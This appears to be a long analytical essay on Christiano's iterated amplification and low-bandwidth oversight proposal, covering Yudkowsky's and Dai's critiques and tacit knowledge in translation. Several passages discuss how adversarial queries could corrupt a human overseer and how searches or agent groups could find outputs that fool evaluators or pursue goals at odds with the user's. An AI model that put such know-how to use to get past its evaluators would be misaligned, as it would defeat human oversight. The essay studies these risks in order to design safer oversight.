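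Rarity measures how hard someone would have to search to find an attack. If the simplest attack on a person has a complexity of 40 bits, a searcher drawing queries at random would expect to go through about a trillion before finding it. Christiano extends the measure to a source that produces some queries more often than others, such as a particular group of users. If η(Q) is the probability that the source produces Q, the complexity of the source is the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all queries. Roughly, this measures how many queries someone would have to draw from µ to get one that looks as though it came from the source.

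Under this definition, a limit on complexity also limits the number of inputs. A query with a complexity of k bits or less has a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ. The probabilities sum to at most one, so there can be at most 2ᵏ such queries. A limit of about 27 bits therefore restricts the overseer to at most about 10⁸ queries.

A common question can still be very hard to answer, however. Many people would think of the question "What should the government do about unemployment?", so its complexity is low, but no single agent with a tiny input could answer it well. If it falls below the basic level k_0, the security argument still gives no reason to divide it further. The measure may be a reasonable guide to which questions are dangerous, but designers can't also use it to judge whether they have divided a task far enough for someone to do it.

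### When a subquestion is simpler than its parent

Suppose an agent working on a query Q asks a subquestion Q′. Christiano wants to know when k(Q′) is less than k(Q), meaning that Q′ is more probable than Q. His example of a subquestion is "When did #1 happen?", which an agent might ask when deciding whether #1 was a cause of the Great Depression, or when deciding whether it was a consequence of the Spanish flu. The more queries that can lead to a subquestion, the more ways the random process can reach it.

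Let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the parents that lead to Q′, and suppose that answering any query involves N subquestions. Half the time, the random process picks a parent and then one of its N subquestions. The probability of reaching Q′ in this way is half the combined probability of its parents, divided by N. Other strategies can only add to this, so

µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N

The subquestion is certain to be simpler than Q if Q accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability, which means that someone who saw only the subquestion would have less than a 1/(2N) chance of guessing that Q was the parent. If N is 16, that chance must be below 1 in 32, so the subquestion must leave out more than five bits of information about its parent.

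The following figures assume 16 subquestions per query and parents that each have a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, or a complexity of 40 bits.

| Possible parents | Their combined probability | Subquestion's probability is at least | Its complexity is at most | Guaranteed saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2⁻³⁶ | 2⁻⁴¹ | 41 bits | None |
| 32 | 2⁻³⁵ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 bits | None |
| 64 | 2⁻³⁴ | 2⁻³⁹ | 39 bits | 1 bit |
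| 1,024 | 2⁻³⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | 35 bits | 5 bits |

With 64 parents the subquestion saves one bit, and with 32 it saves none. With 16, the formula implies that the subquestion could be more complex than the query it came from. It may still be simpler, because the formula counts only one way of arriving at it, which is starting from a parent. A person might well pick a question as ordinary as "When did #1 happen?" without thinking of a parent first.

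If each step saved only one bit, getting from a 100-bit query to 27 bits would take 73 steps, and a tree that divided every query into sixteen at each step would end in about 10⁸⁸ small questions. At five bits per step, 15 steps would be enough, but the tree would still end in about 10¹⁸ questions. Agents would often ask the same subquestion, and distillation between rounds is supposed to make it unnecessary to run the whole tree. Even so, how much each subquestion leaves out makes a great difference. This is a reason to use pointers freely, since every detail an agent hides behind a pointer adds to the number of parents the question could have had. But the next agent may need that detail to answer well.

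Christiano says outright that this definition of complexity can't be the right one, and he expects that someone will find a better one. He suspects that the solution involves a property of networks called small-set expansion. The network here would have a line joining each subquestion to every query that might give rise to it. If it had this property, any small set of points would have lines leading to many points outside the set, so a few subquestions would not lead back to the same few parent queries. He called the analysis an important question and invited others to take it up. As it stands, the argument that questions get simpler holds for subquestions with enough parents, and he has not shown that every query can be divided into such subquestions.

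### Searching the small inputs for attacks

The claim that simple queries are safe to read is easier to investigate, because people can look for counterexamples. Christiano imagines the overseer as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher, briefed on every problem anyone could think of. He asks how many random queries a team would have to try before finding one that corrupts such a person.

A person who produces a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so a hundred million queries would take 500 person-years. Christiano expects the search to be much quicker, because in his view people trying to find attacks would find them between ten and a thousand times as often as people drawing queries at random. That would reduce the work to between half a person-year and 50 person-years. He concludes that it seems easy to test whether a hundred million random queries contain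 an attack. Dedicated teams could do it alongside the collection of training data. He would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful overseer, and if they did, he thinks the developers could probably strengthen the overseer against it.

The speed-up is a guess, and it depends on people recognising what an attack might look like. A directed search would not help find an input that works for reasons nobody has thought of. Random sampling can also miss inputs. A query with a probability of exactly one in 10⁸ has about a 37 percent chance of never appearing in 10⁸ draws, so a clean result would not mean that the team had examined every input the overseer might see. The team would have to go through the permitted set item by item to do that. This is possible with 10⁸ items but not feasible with 10³⁰, where even a thousandfold speed-up would leave about 5 × 10²¹ person-years of work.

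### Groups of safe agents

A thorough search of the small inputs would show that no single agent meets anything that corrupts it, but the group might still do harm. It could do so through the innocent-looking pair of questions described earlier, about the user's values and the best action according to them. Christiano also worries about the methods and arguments that agents in a very large group pass to one another. Some get passed on more than others, and after enough steps, the patterns that survive may be those that are good at spreading. These patterns could come to pursue goals at odds with the user's.

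Christiano thinks it likely that security and reliability amplification, applied to whole groups as well as to individuals, would deal with harmful patterns of this kind, though he says he finds the subject confusing and lacks the tools to analyse it. Amplification does not help with the innocent-looking pair of questions, which the overseer has to know to avoid. He thinks it conceivable that a sufficiently paranoid person could manage this today, but he mainly hopes that theoretical work will make the danger better understood. A high-bandwidth overseer could apply that understanding to a whole plan, but a low-bandwidth overseer never sees one, so the designers would have to build the same caution into its responses to tiny inputs.

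## What it means to call the restricted overseer universal

Christiano accepts that an overseer who sees only tiny inputs will lose some human skills, such as translating a sentence using a sense of the whole that the translator cannot put into words. He proposes to keep splitting tasks anyway, which leaves what he calls an impoverished overseer. He then asks whether this overseer is still universal, meaning whether enough copies working together could become arbitrarily capable or would get stuck at some level.

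The answer depends on which of four claims about the group "universal" stands for:

- it can carry out any program that someone gives it;
- it can find the methods it needs by itself, so that its competence keeps growing as the group does;
- after distillation, it can match any learned system at about the same cost;
- it knows everything that some particular computation knows.

The last claim is a separate idea that Christiano later developed under the name "ascription universality". It compares a question-answering system to a single computation, such as a trained network. The system is universal with respect to the network if it is at least as well informed, so that it takes account of anything one could reasonably say the network believes. An overseer who judges a trained model needs this property, because a model that knows something the overseer doesn't could use that knowledge to mislead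 the overseer. Universality compares two systems as they are, whereas the worry about the impoverished overseer is how competent a group of copies can become.

### Carrying out a program that someone supplies

As Ought showed with the Turing machine, agents who see almost nothing can run any program, and they need even less than that example suggests. Engineers can build any digital computer from memory and a single kind of logic gate, which outputs "no" if both its inputs are "yes" and "yes" otherwise. An overseer who could only give the correct output for each of the gate's four possible pairs of inputs would therefore be universal in the computer scientist's sense, since messages and pointers can serve as the memory.

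We learn almost nothing about the overseer from this, because whoever wrote the program did the thinking, and the agents' good intentions don't affect what the program does. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky (2018) compares agents in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a Turing machine.

### Finding the method without help

Christiano uses the word in a stronger sense, which requires the group to work out its own methods and keep improving them. Such a group will still never be able to solve some problems, including some that individual people can solve, because it lacks the knowledge or expertise. He thinks this may be acceptable if the group has a good policy for using whatever information it can get. A group that knows no French could still be universal if it were good at deciding how to learn French. When people have learned a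 skill from long experience, his test is whether they would still be universal if they had never learned it.

A simplified model replaces delegation with time. One person answers a question after thinking for a day, and each round of amplification doubles the time available. After t rounds the person has 2ᵗ days, which is nearly three years at t = 10 and about 2,900 years at t = 20. The person is universal if they can reach any level of competence given a large enough t. These conditions are easier than those of meta-execution, because the person can remember their earlier work. A low-bandwidth overseer starts again with each tiny input, and the group has to store everything it has learned in messages that no single agent can read as a whole.

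More time does not always help. Yudkowsky imagines a neural network that plays Go somewhat better the longer it runs on a position. A developer trains a second network to jump straight to the state that the first would reach after 100 steps, runs the first network onward from there, and trains again on the result. If the original network stops improving after a while, all its successors will too, and nothing in the procedure measures whether they are playing well. Amplification, unlike AlphaGo, has no outside standard to correct this, so Yudkowsky concludes that it works only if the system being amplified is already capable of being very smart in the limit.

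Christiano agreed that amplification cannot do better than letting a person think for arbitrarily long. He did not think this was a strong objection, because he expected people to converge eventually on good enough answers, even if each person has only a short time. But that expectation is the universality claim itself, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts the claim.

A group could crudely find methods without understanding anything by trying one program after another and keeping whichever gave the best answers. Christiano discusses a milder version for problems that people solve by a flash of insight, in which some agents propose many solutions and others evaluate them. But a search powerful enough to find a brilliant solution may also find one that fools the evaluators. Similarly, a search for the theory that best predicts some data might turn up a theory that is itself a reasoning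 system with its own aims.

Christiano answers that checking should be easier than searching. A theory with its own aims would have to contain thoughts about how to subvert the group, and if agents can understand those thoughts in small pieces, they can reject the theory. Evaluating a candidate theory requires only the smaller searches that the candidate itself performs, so he hopes the argument can start from easy cases and work upwards. The group must therefore be universal at evaluating as well as at inventing, and become more capable without relying on searches whose results nobody can check.

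### From people in general to a small set of questions

The case for the impoverished overseer can be laid out in three steps.

1. People are universal. Enough of them, with enough time, can reach any level of competence.
2. A person can put only a finite number of questions into words in a lifetime. If people are universal, a finite set of questions with their recorded answers is universal too.
3. Some such set is small enough for people to search it for attacks.

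Christiano offers the first step only as a condition, "if humans are universal at all". The argument is hard to make without it, because if people with unlimited time would get stuck, copies of a person who see only fragments would too. The history of science gives the assumption some support, though scientists, unlike these copies, live for decades and read whole books.

The second step follows from the first because human lives are finite, so a lookup table could replace the person. The table would be absurdly large, though. Even for a long paragraph of a hundred words, a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences.

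The first two steps don't make the third more likely. Similarly, chess has a finite number of positions, so a table listing the best move in each must exist, but it doesn't follow that a page of simple rules would play equally well, because not every finite object has a short description. Christiano likewise remarks that finding a small set seems to require a better understanding of intelligence than we have.

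| Set of questions | Approximate size | What is known about it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to one logic gate | 4 | Enough to run any program that someone supplies |
| Queries Christiano would trust to contain no attack | 10⁸ | Nobody has shown that any such set is universal |
| Queries he would not trust | 10³⁰ | Too many for people to search |
| Any hundred words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 10⁴⁰⁰ | Probably universal if people with short texts are |

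The plan needs a universal set near the second row. A universal set of 10⁴⁰ questions would be tiny compared with everything people can ask, and finding one would be a remarkable result in the theory of intelligence, but the set would be useless as a defence.

### An explicit core or a messy one

Christiano calls a small universal set a "core" for reasoning. If the impoverished overseer is universal, the questions simple enough for it to answer form such a core, because consulting a table of its answers often enough would produce arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour. Claiming that the overseer is universal is therefore the same as claiming that these questions form a core, so neither claim can be evidence for the other.

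He distinguishes two possible forms of core. Researchers would understand an explicit core and might be able to write it down. A messy core would be learned from people. It would consist of the way a particular person responds to small inputs, and no one would know why those responses are enough. He gives each form about a 50 percent chance, assuming amplification works well. Both figures are conditional on the plan succeeding, so they don't show how likely he thought success was.

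He would prefer an explicit core because it would make amplification much easier to analyse and might make a trained model's behaviour much easier to verify. He considers finding one a natural problem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. If the institute's style of research proves valuable, he thinks the most likely reason is that it finds an explicit core, rather than a recipe for building an AGI directly. He expects a core to resemble an automated version of the process by which people answer questions like "What is the right decision theory?", and doesn't expect it to contain the answers themselves.

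On these grounds he thought the institute was working on the wrong problems. A successful system would have to be able to settle questions about decision theory later, so he saw little reason for researchers to settle them first. Wei Dai, one of the closest critics of Christiano's plan, had made similar criticisms. But Dai pointed out that the institute then hoped to build an AI for limited tasks, use it to stabilise the world, and solve the remaining problems without time pressure. That aim made its neglect of the core easier to understand.

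A core does not have to be clever. Christiano agreed with Dai that a small core could not reliably detect ambiguities or errors in its understanding of the user. He hopes for a core that can be amplified without introducing a search for harmful results, and that becomes more competent with each round, including at understanding users and noticing ambiguity. He expects it to still be poor at these things after a few rounds, and probably to need information from the outside world before it gets good at them.

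The claim is difficult to test because Christiano would predict that a small group would perform badly whether or not the core is universal. When Dai asked whether anything short of building such an AI could resolve their disagreement, Christiano named several things he hoped to see before AI became very powerful, including real progress towards a core that people could study by experiment, and trials that show how complex tasks break into simpler ones.

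### Human transistors

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano offered money for the best objections to his approach. He awarded $5,000 to Dai for a post, and the discussion around it, about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces, and $3,000 to a commenter who argued that security amplification is probably harder than it looks. The discussion of Dai's post produced the sharpest form of the objection that people restricted to tiny inputs no longer contribute anything human.

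It began with Saunders's defence of the plan, which pointed out that the scheme limits what an agent sees while it works, but not how well people prepare it beforehand. Researchers could train the overseer in AI safety, write a manual with a checklist for acting corrigibly, and spend a long time looking for queries that cause mistakes. The question would then be whether a community of researchers, thinking for as long as they liked, could teach someone with many assistants to notice that a request is ambiguous. It would not matter whether that person could have worked out how to do it in fifteen minutes.

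Dai replied that this seemed as hard as writing an algorithm that models people and reliably finds the errors in its own model. People normally notice ambiguity by using abilities they cannot inspect, and the agents would never see enough to use those abilities. They would follow the manual mechanically, as "human transistors". He asked why researchers who could write such a manual wouldn't just program a computer to follow it.

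Christiano gave two answers, and the one he considers more important is that the algorithm might work but be exponentially slow, and amplification with distillation could make it competitive. Suppose that each agent asks two subquestions and the tree has 40 layers below the root. The bottom layer then contains 2⁴⁰ agents, about a trillion, far too many to run for one answer. If the developers distil after each layer, a training example takes only one agent and two calls to the current model, and after 40 rounds the model approximates the whole tree. This works only if the model can learn what it needs to at every round.

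Dai pointed out that if the algorithm is explicit, nobody needs a human overseer, and there might be better ways to approximate that algorithm. Christiano accepted the first point and said he would be happy with another method that worked equally well, but he didn't expect to find one. The system has to compete with whatever machine learning method developers would otherwise use, such as deep reinforcement learning, in which a large network learns by trial and error. The approximation therefore has to take advantage of the same kind of learning, and he knew of no other proposal that did.

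His other answer was that even people who receive small inputs can express much more than hand-written code. Dai asked for an instruction that is easy to give to a person but hard to turn into an algorithm. Saunders suggested asking for the possible meanings of a word. A person can answer at once, while a programmer would first have to produce a dictionary. Dai replied that dictionaries already exist and do not cost much to make. Saunders then extended the example to grammatical phrases of up to ten words, for which no complete dictionary exists. That is a better example, but it is harder to fit within the limit on the overseer's inputs. Ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can be combined in 10⁴⁰ ways, so a low-bandwidth overseer could accept only a selection of common phrases.

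Christiano's argument from speed applies if the core is explicit. In that case Dai is right that people have become unnecessary, though the method is still useful. Christiano's argument from expressiveness applies if the core is messy, where small human responses have to contain some competence that no programmer knows how to write down. The ten-word example shows that people can add something of this kind at the scale of a phrase, but it gives no reason to think they add enough for unlimited growth.

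### Inventing mathematics one day at a time

Yudkowsky's criticism concerns a less restricted overseer, who works for a whole day. In conversation, Christiano had described people who live for a single day and pass one another's phone numbers around, and none of them sees the whole. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". The name comes from the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows written rules so well that the room he sits in gives correct replies in Chinese. Searle used the example to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. Yudkowsky draws a different lesson, that if the room understands something the man doesn't, the man's preferences cannot guide it, and he can't even make it order the food he likes.

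Christiano had asked for a task that such a system could never manage. Yudkowsky chose inventing Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives (which describe how a slope changes) without writing them all out. The agents are clever but run for only one day, starting with arithmetic and able to learn algebra by the evening. Yudkowsky asked how a series of these agents could invent the method unless they were running an AGI that they did not understand.

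Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, though it was already out of date, because he wanted an idea with no simple everyday metaphor. Someone can grasp a second derivative by thinking of acceleration, but no comparable picture would explain Hessian-free optimisation well enough for a person without real mathematics to use it in a design. Even if one existed, a person who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

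He added that the real agents might be even weaker. They could run for only a day, because developers cannot collect enough training examples if each takes a month, and he understood that they might be less intelligent than an average person. He was not sure that people with an IQ of 90 who lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel. If the group did become clever, it might be by running a powerful search for whatever its members approved of, and he would expect that search to manipulate them. He had far fewer doubts about a civilisation of long-lived copies of Christiano, which he believed could do good things.

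Christiano replied that he had never argued that a system of aligned parts is aligned. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimisation within a system. His plan was to start with weak agents that don't optimise in these ways, combine them so that they become more capable without introducing such optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that if the group could become capable only through harmful optimisation, the plan would not have solved the original problem. He thought he and Yudkowsky really disagreed about whether thinking can be decomposed, and he hoped to settle this by finding simple tasks on which their intuitions differed and running the experiment.

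As one reader observed, companies seem to offer some support for Christiano, since they produce things that no employee fully understands and yet don't go badly out of control. But the reader attributed this to executives having a fairly good idea of the whole. A high-bandwidth group could have someone in that position, but a low-bandwidth group could not, because its members are not allowed to read a summary written for executives.

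In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Christiano thought there was a good chance that people with moderate training could learn to break a task like designing Hessian-free optimisation into tiny pieces without becoming human transistors. If so, he hoped for good demonstrations within one or two years. In these partial demonstrations, ordinary people would stand in for some branches of the tree and expand them into small steps only when challenged. Two years later, another reader asked whether the demonstrations had appeared, and Christiano said they had not. He was happy with the progress on some physics questions, which he considered easier than the original task, but said it had been much slower than he had hoped. He invited the reader to come back in another year and to treat a further lack of progress as new evidence.

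### How short is too short

In another discussion under the same post, commenters tried to find the point at which people function only as components, like transistors. One argued that working out how to scan a human brain and run it on a computer at 10,000 times normal speed would take a competent scientist at least a year of reasoning, gathering knowledge and building on it. If the agents had too little time to do this themselves, the reasoning would have to happen in a kind of virtual machine made out of them, much as an ant colony does things that no ant understands. Nobody would know how to keep that machine safe, so well-meaning agents would either refuse to run it or run it at great risk.

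Christiano asked whether 100,000 scientists thinking for a week each, one after another, could really not match one scientist thinking for a year. Together they would have about 1,900 years. He could imagine someone believing they couldn't match the single scientist on problems that need unusual creativity or concepts that people handle by intuition. He could also imagine believing it about low-bandwidth oversight, where each person receives fewer than 100 bits. But he couldn't see how it would be true for brain emulation, with a week each.

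The commenter accepted a week per scientist but not a much shorter period. Ten million scientists with ten minutes each have about 190 years between them, but the commenter doubted they could match one scientist with a week, unless they acted as transistors. Scientists have to learn what others have discovered before they can add to it. That might take a day or two, which leaves time in a week for new work, but it could not be done in half an hour. The commenter saw no difference in kind between ten-minute scientists and low-bandwidth oversight. Another participant worried that even a week might be too short, because on a hard engineering problem each scientist might only have time to digest the earlier work before handing over to a successor.

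Christiano replied that no one person has to hold all the knowledge. Suppose a theory holds that only one possible world meets two conditions. A group could store the theory by having a different person keep track of each condition. He argued that people can distribute anything they can formalise. On this view, intuition quickly reaches conclusions that formal steps would reach slowly, and slowness is acceptable in the imaginary tree. He asked for examples from modern science of understanding that short-lived people could not divide up this way.

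This is a good answer for knowledge that people have formalised, such as calculus. But a universal group also has to make discoveries, which people usually make first and formalise later. The argument would have to cover the time when a scientist has a promising idea but cannot yet state it. Rohin Shah, who summarised the debate in his *Alignment Newsletter*, had a weak intuition that many important tasks do not decompose easily, but was optimistic that experiments could settle the question.

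### Matching a trained system at the same cost

Even if the impoverished overseer is universal in Christiano's sense, the plan could still fail, because he also requires the finished system to be competitive. Yudkowsky had understood one of Christiano's suggestions to involve training a million predictors so that at least one would be honest. This would multiply the computation required by a million, and Yudkowsky wanted a factor closer to twenty. Christiano replied that even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed", and that the million predictors had been only one possible technique, about which he had since become pessimistic.

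The size of the tree doesn't count towards this overhead. Christiano says the tree's total computation should generally be impractically large, since distillation means nobody ever has to run it. He expected that avoiding harmful optimisation would require a larger tree for the same performance, but hoped it would add little to the trained model. The constraint that matters is on the difficulty of learning. If a rival can train a network to do a task directly, an amplified system has to learn that task and all the subtasks the tree uses to do it, and learning them all must not be much harder than learning the task alone.

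Dai gave an example in which it would be. A developer wants to predict some property of a molecule, and a network learns to do this from measurements. An overseer who knows quantum mechanics would divide the problem into the steps of a physical simulation, which is probably much harder for a network to learn than the property itself. An overseer who does not know quantum mechanics would have to divide up the task of discovering it, which is harder still. A tree of unlimited size could answer the question with either overseer. But the developers have to distil after each round, and a model that cannot learn one of the intermediate skills will never reach the later rounds.

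Christiano had already accepted, in discussing a similar example, that this is a general restriction on his method. He said of the molecule that the amplified system should find whatever structure allows the rival network to make its predictions, even if that structure is just a rule that happens to fit the data. It doesn't have to go through quantum mechanics. He compared this to working out what a random circuit of 20 gates does from its inputs and outputs alone, where everyone eventually has to guess and check. A universal core doesn't show that an unexplained rule is safe to use, so the designers would need a separate argument for that. A system that avoided such rules would perform worse than one that used them.

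The low-bandwidth limit probably makes this problem worse, since smaller pieces mean more intermediate skills to learn. In a later forum discussion about overseeing trained models, one participant wrote that a low-bandwidth overseer "seems unlikely to be competitive", though it would be nice if it worked. They gave no argument for this and didn't estimate how large the disadvantage would be. They preferred to filter harmful inputs out of HCH, and expected the human to leave the process early, after which the model would split up tasks by consulting itself. When another participant asked whether Christiano agreed, they recalled that he had last put the odds between the high-bandwidth and low-bandwidth versions at 50/50.

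## Skills that cannot be put into words

Translation is Wei Dai's main example of a skill that would be lost if the work were divided into small pieces. A fluent translator reads a sentence and knows what it means, but she can't say how she knows. Dai concluded that an overseer who never sees a whole sentence could not use this knowledge. Christiano accepted the example, but he and Dai disagreed about how much else would be lost, and whether the losses would include the ability to be helpful.

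### The translation argument

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A translator has seen a great many sentences with their translations, and from these examples she has learned to translate new ones.
2. She can't inspect what she has learned. She can only use it, by reading a whole sentence and seeing which translation comes to mind.
3. In meta-execution, no agent reads the whole sentence.
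4. Therefore no agent can use what the translator learned, and the group translates worse than she would alone.

Dai compares the translator's knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a large neural network. Nobody can read a rule of French off the weights. The only way to access that knowledge is to give the network the kind of input it was trained on, which for a translator means sentences in context. Extra copies of the translator don't help, because none of them gets the input needed to use the skill they all have.

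Two of the premises are a little too strong. The third doesn't account for common sentences, since the low-bandwidth overseer's fixed set of inputs can include "Where is the station?" in full. The second doesn't account for the translator's knowledge of words and short phrases, which she can use even when she sees only those. With these corrections, the argument shows only that the group loses whatever part of the skill depends on seeing more than the allowance permits. That may be nothing for a short, familiar sentence, but it could be a great deal for a new sentence of twenty words.

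### An ambiguous sentence in pieces

The French sentence "La petite brise la glace" is a stock example of ambiguity. It can mean "The little girl breaks the ice" or "The little breeze chills her". If the sentence before it says a woman has gone out without her coat, a French reader would probably take the second meaning and might not notice the first.

In an invented run of meta-execution, four agents each receive one word after the opening "La" and reply with its most likely meaning.

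| Word | Likely reply | Meaning the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| petite | little girl | little (describing the next word) |
| brise | breaks | breeze |
| la | the | her |
| glace | ice | chills |

A fifth agent joins the replies into "The little girl breaks the ice". The sentence is fluent English, and an agent asked whether it makes sense would say yes. All four replies are correct as dictionary entries, so checking them one at a time would not reveal the mistake either.

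More careful agents would list both meanings of each word. Four choices between two meanings give sixteen combinations, and French grammar allows only two of them as complete sentences. An agent could then compare these two with the earlier sentence about the coat. Agents who see very little can therefore handle this ambiguity if someone thinks to list "chills" and to ask about the coat, which is easy to arrange when linguists have already analyzed the example.

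Dai asked Christiano to show how the system would find the meaning of a subtler, twenty-word sentence about some of the undisciplined children in a teacher's class, who "couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time". Christiano's agent has only a pointer to the list of words. It considers the ways of splitting the list in two, asks other agents for the most plausible meanings of each part, and then asks what each pair of meanings could mean when combined. Further agents judge how plausible a result is by considering what would follow from it, how else a speaker could have said the same thing, and how likely anyone is to want to say it.

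Twenty words can be divided into nested pairs in about 1.8 billion ways, but they contain only 210 runs of consecutive words, so a system that stored its answers would not have to consider each division separately. The difficult part is judging plausibility, which a fluent reader does by feel. Christiano's quick version reached a straightforward reading, in which the sentence reports that certain children couldn't sit still. He thought Dai had another reading in mind, that the undisciplined children generally tended to be like this. He said the system would have to go much deeper to find that reading, perhaps by searching a very large database for similar uses or looking for nearby meanings that a speaker might have confused with the literal one. He added that he might have missed yet another reading, since he hadn't done the full analysis.

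People still contribute something in this scheme, such as their sense of English. In another of Christiano's examples, a person sees only the phrase "something you design for the present" and has to list plausible meanings. The sample answer describes a thing that someone regularly designs for use at the time of designing it, with a pointer for each part of that description. A person would also realize, without any instructions, that "present" might mean a gift. The phrase is short enough to read safely, at least if it is common.

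But the person's sense of English now supplies only fragments, and explicit linguistics has to join them. Dai asked what would happen if the overseer lacked a concept that linguistics needs, such as implicature, which is what a speaker suggests without saying. "Some of the children", for instance, suggests "not all of them". Fluent speakers use implicature all the time without knowing the word. A group that works in fragments would have to invent the concept before it could take implicature into account, and linguists may not have found every such concept. A rival developer can avoid the problem by training a network directly on sentences paired with their translations. Dai pointed out that machine learning had learned to translate that way without learning to do linguistics, so the group has the same handicap as in his example of the molecule.

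### What Christiano is willing to lose

Christiano would still split tasks into small pieces and accept worse translations. After enough rounds of amplification, the agent may know no French and only be able to suggest consulting a dictionary.

He thinks this might be acceptable if the impoverished overseer is still universal and good at using the information it can get, including the knowledge of human experts. The agent can store what it finds out in its memory, which he argues can hold knowledge as rich as anything the agent might have learned in training. To stay competitive, the group must regain enough of the skill this way.

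Relying on outside knowledge brings back some of the danger that the small inputs were meant to remove, because a dictionary or a human expert may be wrong or hostile. Christiano acknowledges that the agent will have to weigh the benefits against the risks each time. He claims only that this problem may now be separate from the problem of training the agent. During training, the overseer would still see only small, searched inputs. The trained agent would decide later which sources to trust about French.

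An agent that knows no French can recognise that it needs help, but the lack of some other skills is harder to notice. The agents that produced "The little girl breaks the ice" had no reason to look for help, because they didn't know they had misread anything.

### Polanyi and the problem of attending to parts

The translator has what Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, called tacit knowledge. He began his book *The Tacit Dimension* from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". His first example is that we can pick out a face among a million without being able to say how.

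*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, a philosophical study, points out that Polanyi's phrase leaves open what kind of "cannot" he meant. Perhaps we can put each part of the knowledge into words but not all of it at once, or perhaps some parts can never be put into words. The difference matters a great deal for meta-execution, because a tree of agents with pointers is a good way to collect knowledge that people can state one part at a time, but a larger tree will not help with parts they can't put into words.

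Elsewhere, Polanyi gives a reason to expect trouble even with parts that we can name. He distinguishes between attending to something and relying on it to attend to something else, as a reader relies on the words of a sentence while attending to what it means. He argues that we can't know a thing in both ways at the same time, and that if we concentrate wholly on one part, we destroy its meaning, by which he means what it contributes to the whole. Meta-execution requires every agent to concentrate on a part. On Polanyi's account, then, the agent who reads "glace" loses both the neighbouring words and the way a reader normally uses that word to understand the rest.

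Polanyi thought scientific discovery worked similarly. In *The Structure of Tacit-Knowing*, a lecture at Duke University, Polanyi (1964) argued that the mind can find order in nature by grasping how clues fit together. If he was right, the impoverished overseer has a more serious problem than bad translations. A universal group must make discoveries to replace what it has lost, and seeing only small pieces would weaken its ability to make them.

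Polanyi's argument describes human attention and doesn't show that a group has to work the same way. A pointer lets one agent ask what "glace" would contribute to a sentence about a cold day, and lets another combine the contributions. Polanyi gives good reason to think that no single agent will understand the sentence, but the group may still be able to represent that understanding in messages, depending on why the knowledge is tacit.

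### Three reasons why knowledge stays tacit

In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to why nobody has stated it. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort. Somatic tacit knowledge is what our bodies can do without our being able to describe how, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society and includes the rules of its language. Collins ranks their resistance to being made explicit as weak, medium and strong, respectively.

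In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, Collins says that relational knowledge stays tacit "for no deep reason". People may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a beginner needs to hear. A translator might know that a certain client always calls its customers "members" but never have thought to mention it. Collins adds that people can make such knowledge explicit a bit at a time, which would suit meta-execution well. The designers could question the overseer at length before training starts and write down the answers.

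Interviewers would still have to know what to ask. In the 1970s, Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories trying to build the TEA laser, a new type that American scientists already had working. He found that nobody managed to copy it from written sources alone, without learning something crucial from personal contact. One important detail was the length of a wire at the top of the device. Some scientists copied a working design with a short wire without knowing that the length mattered. An interviewer could have questioned them all day and never heard about it. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that those scientists may have had no knowledge of the wire, tacit or otherwise. Either way, an overseer's manual would leave out the wire.

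Somatic knowledge is harder to recover, but Collins thinks it is explicable in principle. Polanyi himself gave a formula for staying on a bicycle. A rider who is tipping over should steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that depends on the speed v and the angle of imbalance α:

r ∝ v²/α

Doubling the speed therefore makes the required curve four times as wide. No human rider could apply this formula quickly enough, but a robot might, so Collins regards this part of cycling as less tacit than it seemed. Agents in the imaginary tree of copies could also apply it, working in small steps, because slowness would not matter there. But someone other than the rider had to find the formula by studying riding from the outside. If a translator's sense of a sentence comes from the wiring of her brain, scientists might one day describe it, but until then the overseer has no formula to follow.

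*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* argues that Collins confuses what a person knows with the task the person performs. A cycling robot shows that someone can specify the task, but it doesn't change how a human cyclist knows how to ride. Dai and Christiano are also partly concerned with different things. Dai says that splitting loses the overseer's knowledge. Christiano can agree, because he only needs the group to be able to do the task in some way. But a machine that can do the task doesn't show that the group can, because the agents need a description they can use in small pieces. A translation network, for example, reproduces the translator's performance, yet its weights are no easier to put into words than her intuitions.

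Collective knowledge is the kind that Collins thinks nobody can make explicit "as far as we can foresee". In his reply, he clarifies that small improvements on what we now know will not change this, though he does not predict that it will stay that way forever. In his example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but it can't judge how far a loaf may vary and still be acceptable, because that standard belongs to the community. Similarly, a translator into French has to choose between "tu" and "vous" for the English "you". The right choice depends on the relationship between the people concerned, and on customs that differ between groups and change over time. A manual could list the usual cases, but someone would have to update it as the customs changed.

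*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* disputes this third kind. It argues that Collins, like earlier theorists of shared assumptions, mistakes claims about what must logically be so for facts about groups. It proposes to explain how people understand one another without appealing to anything a group possesses collectively. This would remove the puzzle of where such knowledge is, but the translator would still have learned when to say "vous" from years among French speakers, and might still be unable to explain it.

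Collins stresses that the three kinds usually occur together, and translation seems to involve all of them. The designers could recover the relational part by preparing well, but they could not recover the somatic part until someone had a theory of it. It may never be possible to write the collective part down as a fixed set of instructions, so the system would need continuing contact with people who speak the language. Christiano is willing for the system to end up with no French and then consult outside sources, which fits this last case fairly well, though the agents would have to judge those sources without the ear for language they have lost.

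### What experiments on faces add

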